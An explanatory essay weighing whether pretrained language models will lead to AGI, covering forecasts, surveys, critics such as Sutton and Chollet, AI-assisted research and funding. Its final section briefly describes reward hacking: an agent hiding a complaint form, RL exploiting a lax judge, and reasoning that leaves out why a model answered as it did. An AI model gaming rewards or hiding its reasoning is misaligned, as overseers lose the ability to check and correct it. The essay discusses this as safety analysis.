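The believer in Patel's 2023 essay made better predictions than the sceptic. He argued that RL would become practical once a base model could solve a problem once in a hundred tries, because training could then raise its success rate to 10 and later 90 percent. DeepSeek published a result much like this 13 months later. The essay also quotes a guess by Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that data "will not be a blocker". That has held so far, but the guess has no end date, so it could still turn out to be wrong.

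Simple extrapolation has also worked over short periods. Epoch AI fitted its trend line to models released up to June 2026. The line predicted a score of 165.3 points for 3 September, with a 90 percent interval from 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that day, scored 167. Three months is not a demanding test, but the prediction would probably have missed if the trend had broken down.

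Longer extrapolations have sometimes been too low. METR originally estimated, in March 2025, that time horizons double about every seven months. At that rate, o1's 40 minutes would have grown to 2 hours 40 minutes by February 2026. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and the bottom of its interval was 5 hours.

The *AI 2027* scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, was too optimistic on the same measure. According to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, it predicted that by late 2026 models would complete software tasks that take people months. Mythos Preview completed tasks that take people about 4 hours, with 80 percent success. Naam also cites a chart by Benjamin Todd that extrapolates from newer models and reaches only 30 to 40 hours.

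Naam thinks models are much further behind in real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about tasks inside their companies, he estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

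Part of this gap comes from how each side measures human time. METR's professionals are new to the task, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. If the expert is ten times faster, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. Even that is a problem for anyone who uses the benchmark to predict when AI will replace researchers, and Naam reports that the gap is growing.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's finding about Anthropic puts the speed-up of AI research several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR is right, the scenario underestimated how much AI would speed up research by now, even though it overestimated how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete would grow.

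### What experts were asked

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published the survey that critics cite most often. It had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, and 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed.

That result is evidence that pretraining alone is insufficient. Someone who expects AGI to come from a pretrained model with some new way of learning on the job could have answered "very unlikely", and so could someone who thinks LLMs are useless as a starting point. The survey also came before most of the progress made since reasoning models appeared.

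In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) expects it in 2047.

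Neither survey shows how many experts think the first AGI will be developed from a language model. A median of 2050 could come from people who expect LLMs to improve slowly, or from people who expect LLMs to fail and something else to replace them.

### How the route enters a forecast

Forecasts like *AI 2027* extrapolate from current methods. In their simplest form, they take today's time horizon, choose one that would count as AGI or as an automated researcher, and calculate

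time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. That is 20 months if each doubling takes 89 days, and about four years if it takes seven months. Real forecasting models add more detail, but this calculation assumes that nothing essential is missing. Sutskever, LeCun and Marcus all think something is, and the trend can't be used to predict how long it takes to find a new idea.

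A forecaster who is unsure whether scaling will lead to AGI can assign a probability to each outcome. In 2023, Patel gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30 percent chance that "LLMs and anything even roughly in that vein" would fail.

| | Chance that this is the case | AGI by 2032, if so | AGI by 2040, if so |
|---|---|---|---|
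| The current route suffices | 60% | 70% | 95% |
| AGI needs a new idea | 40% | 10% | 40% |

The overall chance of AGI by 2032 is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46

and by 2040 it is 0.73. Someone who gives the current route only a 30 percent chance but agrees with everything else gets 0.28 and 0.57. Much of the disagreement about dates can therefore come from disagreement about the route.

By the same numbers, if AGI arrives by 2032, the chance that it came by the current route is 0.42/0.46, or about 91 percent. The person who started at 30 percent would then put it at 75 percent. If 2032 passes without AGI, the first forecaster's confidence that the current route suffices should fall from 60 to 33 percent.

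Even if AGI needs a new idea, pretraining could still be the right start, because the idea might be a way for a pretrained model to keep learning. If half the early successes in the second row are of that kind, about 96 percent of the cases in which AGI arrives by 2032 begin with pretraining. The exact figure depends on the invented inputs, but the direction holds as long as a missing idea makes early AGI less likely. People who expect AGI within a few years are therefore mostly relying on pretrained models, and those who think pretraining is the wrong start have a good reason to expect AGI later.

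## Whether to keep pursuing pretraining alongside other routes

Researchers and investors have to decide which routes to pursue, while a forecaster only has to estimate which one will work. Someone can expect a better method to replace pretraining and still think pretraining is worth pursuing now, as Patel does. Sutton, Chollet, LeCun and Sutskever each give reasons to think the concentration on language models has harmed AI research.

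### Patel's case for a temporary method

Patel doesn't set out his argument formally, but it amounts to this:

1. A method that people will later abandon can still be how they reach its replacement. Patel thinks civilisation could not have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels and fusion plants without fossil fuels.
2. Starting from human data doesn't have to stop a system from surpassing people. AlphaGo learned from human games and still became superhuman.
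3. A method that needs no human data will probably beat the best pretrained systems eventually, as AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo.
4. So the eventual success of such a method doesn't show that pretraining can't lead to the first AGI, or that developers should drop it now.

The conclusion follows, but it only removes one argument against pretraining. It gives no reason to think that pretraining will reach AGI.

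Patel's two examples also support different claims. On his account, fossil fuels were indispensable, but AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, so the Go example shows only that human data need not do lasting harm. AlphaStar is better evidence that a system may need human data, as is the difficulty of getting a first success when RL starts from random weights.

The comparison with fuel assumes part of what Sutton disputes. A factory can make solar panels with electricity from coal because electricity is the same whatever its source, but Sutton doubts that what a model learns from text is any use to a system that learns from experience. The evidence favours Patel in mathematics and programming, where RL has built on pretrained knowledge with great success. Nobody has shown the same for running a business or caring for a patient.

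Fossil fuels also had a drawback that Patel leaves out. Cheap coal and oil led people to build power stations, vehicles and industries that depended on them, which made cleaner energy harder to adopt. Sutton expects a similar problem with language models, now that people have built chips, software and careers around them.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019) bases his case in *The Bitter Lesson* on a pattern he found repeatedly in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into programs, which helped at first. Then progress levelled off, and more general methods that made better use of cheap computation overtook those programs. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech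 recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

In principle, researchers could use human knowledge and still develop methods that scale, but the essay gives three reasons why they tend not to. Work on one takes time away from the other, people become psychologically committed to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

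Pretraining may not belong with the methods that lost out in the history "The Bitter Lesson" describes. Those programs contained knowledge that researchers put in by hand, whereas a language model finds patterns in data. "The Bitter Lesson" also credits "learning on huge training sets" for deep learning's success in speech recognition, and those training sets were recordings of people.

Sutton told Patel that whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson is "an interesting question". They use massive computation, but only up to the limits of the internet, and they also take in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another instance of the lesson. But this prediction can't count as evidence that the lesson applies.

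Go offers a test of lock-in because DeepMind's early program learned from human games. DeepMind stopped using those games within two years of beating Lee Sedol, so starting with them had not trapped its researchers. A research team with one program can change direction more easily than companies with billions of dollars in revenue, but the leading laboratories have already moved much of their effort from pretraining to RL, which suggests that they can adapt too. They all still begin with pretraining, which could be because they are locked in or because they have found that it works.

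Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about the past 70 years and need not hold for the next 70. The lesson holds partly because computation has grown much faster than the number of researchers, so methods that depend on researchers' ingenuity fall behind. Patel had suggested that if AI systems could do research, the supply of researchers would grow with computation, and careful tuning by hand might scale too. Sutton saw little reason to bring in other agents' expertise when AlphaZero had done so well from experience alone.

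### Whether language models crowded out better ideas

In Patel's *Francois Chollet*, an interview from June 2024, Chollet estimated that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years, both because it had caused leading laboratories to stop publishing their research and because the excitement about LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He sees LLMs as an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He said that perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI around 2015, yet the field progressed faster because they explored more directions.

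Chollet offered no calculation for his figure of five to ten years. The secrecy is harmful, but it isn't specific to pretraining, since companies would probably have guarded any technology they expected to earn them billions. His complaint about the concentration on LLMs is more relevant, but later events weaken it. In the same interview, he said he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the fly to tasks that were truly new to it. He doubted that an LLM would reach 80 percent on his puzzles within a year.

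Six months later, OpenAI's o3 passed that mark when it used enough computation. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Research he had considered misguided had quickly produced much of what he was asking for. He could still reply that the important part was the search OpenAI had added, and that a field with more varied interests would have found it earlier.

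LeCun has described the same pressure at Meta. In a Financial Times interview, summarised in Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026), he said that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, supported his research on world models, but that the people hired for the company's new superintelligence effort were entirely focused on LLMs. He said that staying had become politically difficult. Many of the new hires had arrived with Meta's $14.3 billion investment in the data company Scale AI. His account suggests that a popular method can push out others even when the person in charge wants to fund both. LeCun left and started AMI Labs, but a less famous researcher might not have been able to.

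In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said the field was back in an age of research. He explained that companies had all chosen pretraining because they knew more data and computation would give them a better model, while paying for research is risky because nobody knows whether an idea will work. The result, he said, is a world with "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

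Sutskever expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". He estimates that a system that can learn as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. He thinks that until then companies could earn enormous revenue from methods that never lead to such a system, so commercial success wouldn't prove him wrong.

His main evidence is the gap between models' test scores and their behaviour in ordinary use. A model may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He thinks a student who does very well after only 100 hours is likely to have the better career. He suspects that companies widen the gap by designing RL exercises with well-known benchmarks in mind.

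This is a plausible explanation of why scores mislead, but it doesn't identify a better route. Sutskever said he has ideas about why people generalise so well, but that circumstances prevent him from discussing them, so outsiders can't judge whether they would replace pretraining or improve what developers do with a pretrained model.

### What diversion could cost

Suppose that pretraining followed by other kinds of training has a 50 percent chance of leading to AGI by some date, and that a route without pretraining has a 20 percent chance. If success on one route is independent of success on the other, the chance that at least one works is

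1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.60

Now suppose language models attract so many talented people that the other route's chance falls by half, to 10 percent. The chance that at least one works is then

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.55

If diverting resources to language models has lowered the other route's chance of reaching AGI by five percentage points, to 20 percent, the critics would be right that language models did harm. But giving up on pretraining would do far more harm, because it would leave only that 20 percent chance.

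Language models might also help people working on the alternative, for example by writing their code. The table lists two more examples.

| Situation | Pretraining route | Other route | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither route affects the other | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Language models draw away talent | 50% | 10% | 55% |
| They draw away talent, but their help makes up for it | 50% | 20% | 60% |
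| Their help outweighs the lost talent | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| Nobody works on pretraining | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Someone who gives pretraining only a 5 percent chance should drop it if pursuing it halves the other route's chance, because pursuing both then gives a 14.5 percent chance of success, compared with 20 percent for the other route alone. So two people can agree about how much talent language models attract but disagree about whether that is a problem.

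Assuming the two routes are independent is also generous. Both may need the same missing idea, such as a reliable way to keep learning without forgetting. If the other route could succeed only if pretraining also succeeded, pursuing both would give no more than a 50 percent chance of success.

### Language models as research assistants

If language models speed up the search for their successor, Patel's argument is stronger, because pretraining would then be useful even if no pretrained system ever became AGI.

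Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

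Claude has also carried out a small research project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A method scored 0 percent if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent if it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, with computation costing about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

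The evidence that Claude can decide what to try next is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher took a detour, and asked its models what they would have done instead. A second copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's actual choice in 64 percent of cases. Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher could have done better, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgement than people.

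OpenAI's researchers have also come to rely on AI agents. The median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August, according to a chart from a company report that Willison (2026) reproduces. This measures how much they use the agents, but not how many more discoveries they make.

Most of the tasks Claude does best have a fixed goal and a clear score, such as making training code faster. Faster training code helps a laboratory with the method it already uses, so Claude's help could widen pretraining's lead over other methods. But Claude can also do much of the coding and experimental work needed to test an unfamiliar method. Anthropic acknowledges that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that overcoming a stall might take a new architecture. It considers a stall unlikely because none of the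 capabilities it can measure has started to level off.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such help would let progress keep accelerating without additional researchers or chips. Their model tracks how efficiently algorithms turn computation into capability. By one measure, this efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, since training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 now takes a seven-hundredth of the time. Progress accelerates by itself if

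s + c × r > 1

Here s is the percentage by which a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly speeds up the search for further improvements. It can be small or negative, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. The same 1 percent improvement raises AI capabilities by c percent, and each 1 percent rise in capabilities speeds up the search by r percent. With invented values of s = 0.4, c = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the sum s + cr is 0.8 and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes twice as helpful to researchers, so that r = 1, the sum is 1.2 and growth speeds up.

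Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, and if the gains compound, 9 percent per point would multiply productivity by about 3.3 each year, while 15 percent would multiply it by 7.

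The estimate of 9 percent could easily be wrong, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI could also help a lot without reaching the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a similar model that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself.

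The choice of route depends more on what kind of research AI speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI becomes very good at some kinds of optimisation but not at other ways of improving algorithms. Progress could then depend on human judgement. It could also depend on chips for experiments, in which case AI assistants would help most at the companies that already have the most chips.

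### Where the money goes

Companies pursuing other methods have far less money. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by November 2025, and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. In his interview with Sutskever, Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. At that rate, the two start-ups' combined funding would last eight to ten months. Microsoft's planned spending on data centres in 2025 was about 20 times that funding.

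Sutskever replied that the gap in research is smaller than these sums suggest, because large companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects and product features. He also thinks that testing an idea doesn't require the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, needed only two GPUs. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64, which he equates to roughly two of today's. Patel pointed out that people were convinced of the transformer's value only as it was shown to work with more computation, and Sutskever agreed.

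The routes aren't funded entirely separately either. Google has paid for Gemini as well as AlphaZero and models that simulate the world. Ineffable Intelligence, a company that hopes to replace language models, gets chips through Google Cloud, so it benefits from data centres that demand for language models helped pay for.

The funding imbalance still matters when deciding where to put the next billion dollars. Suppose that billion would raise pretraining's chance of reaching AGI only from 50 to 50.1 percent, because pretraining already has so much money, but would raise the other route's chance from 20 to 22 percent. If the routes are independent, spending it on pretraining raises the overall chance of AGI by 0.08 percentage points, and spending it on the other route raises that chance by 1 point. A funder can therefore think pretraining is much more likely to succeed and still support an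 alternative. Investors who want a quick return may prefer pretraining, since language models already bring in revenue.

### Safety as a reason to prefer a route

These calculations treat a higher chance of AGI as good. People who worry about losing control of AGI also have to ask which route would produce a system that humans can supervise.

Pretrained models have the practical advantage that the reasoning they write out before answering is mostly readable, because they learned to write from people. A developer can search it for signs that a model is planning to cheat on a test. An agent that learned only from its own experience would have no reason to think in words, and Silver and Sutton expect such agents to reason in whatever way works.

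RL can weaken this advantage. When training rewards only the final answer, nothing keeps the reasoning readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, began mixing Chinese and English. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what actually led to its answer. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra can handle much longer tasks than researchers had predicted, which makes this concern more pressing because people have less reasoning to check.

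Agents trained purely on reward can also score well without doing what their designers intended. Suppose a company rewards an agent for reducing the number of customer complaints. The agent can fix what customers complain about, or it can make the complaint form hard to find. If it learned from scratch, the number of complaints is its only information about the goal. A pretrained model has been trained on enough text about business to infer what the company wants, and a manager can state it in a sentence.

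But a model can know what people want and still do something else. RL can also teach a pretrained model to exploit a badly designed reward, as when a judge gave full marks to strings of meaningless letters. The risk also applies to today's language models, though they start with some knowledge of human intentions. Sutskever told Patel that the answer may be to avoid building "an RL agent in the usual sense". People pursue a reward for a while, he said, then tire of it and pursue another.

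Sutskever also suggests that poor generalisation makes AI harder to align with human values. A model that learned those values from examples may misapply them in situations unlike those examples. If he is right, a new method that generalised much better could be safer than pretraining, even if its reasoning were harder to read.

Another advantage of language models is that people see each generation before the next one arrives. Patel argued that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because engineers found failures in use and corrected them. Safe Superintelligence had planned to build superintelligence without releasing weaker products first. But Sutskever told Patel that he now places more importance on releasing AI gradually, because even most people who work on AI can't imagine how powerful it will become until they see it.

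Some people think reaching AGI sooner would not be a benefit, whatever the route, because nobody yet knows how to control it. They would see the five to ten years that Chollet thinks the field has lost as extra time for safety research, and would welcome the news that pretraining is a dead end. Anthropic, which is trying to build such systems, describes three possible futures and says the one in which progress stalls would give governments and societies the most time to adapt.

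Delay could also make the arrival of AGI more abrupt. If language models stopped improving while companies kept building data centres, whoever found a better method could immediately run it on an enormous scale, and people would have had few intermediate systems to learn from. A slowdown would therefore have to cover chips as well as training runs, and it would have to apply to every route to AGI. The limits that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed depend partly on how well a model predicts text, which is a poor measure of an agent that never learned from text.
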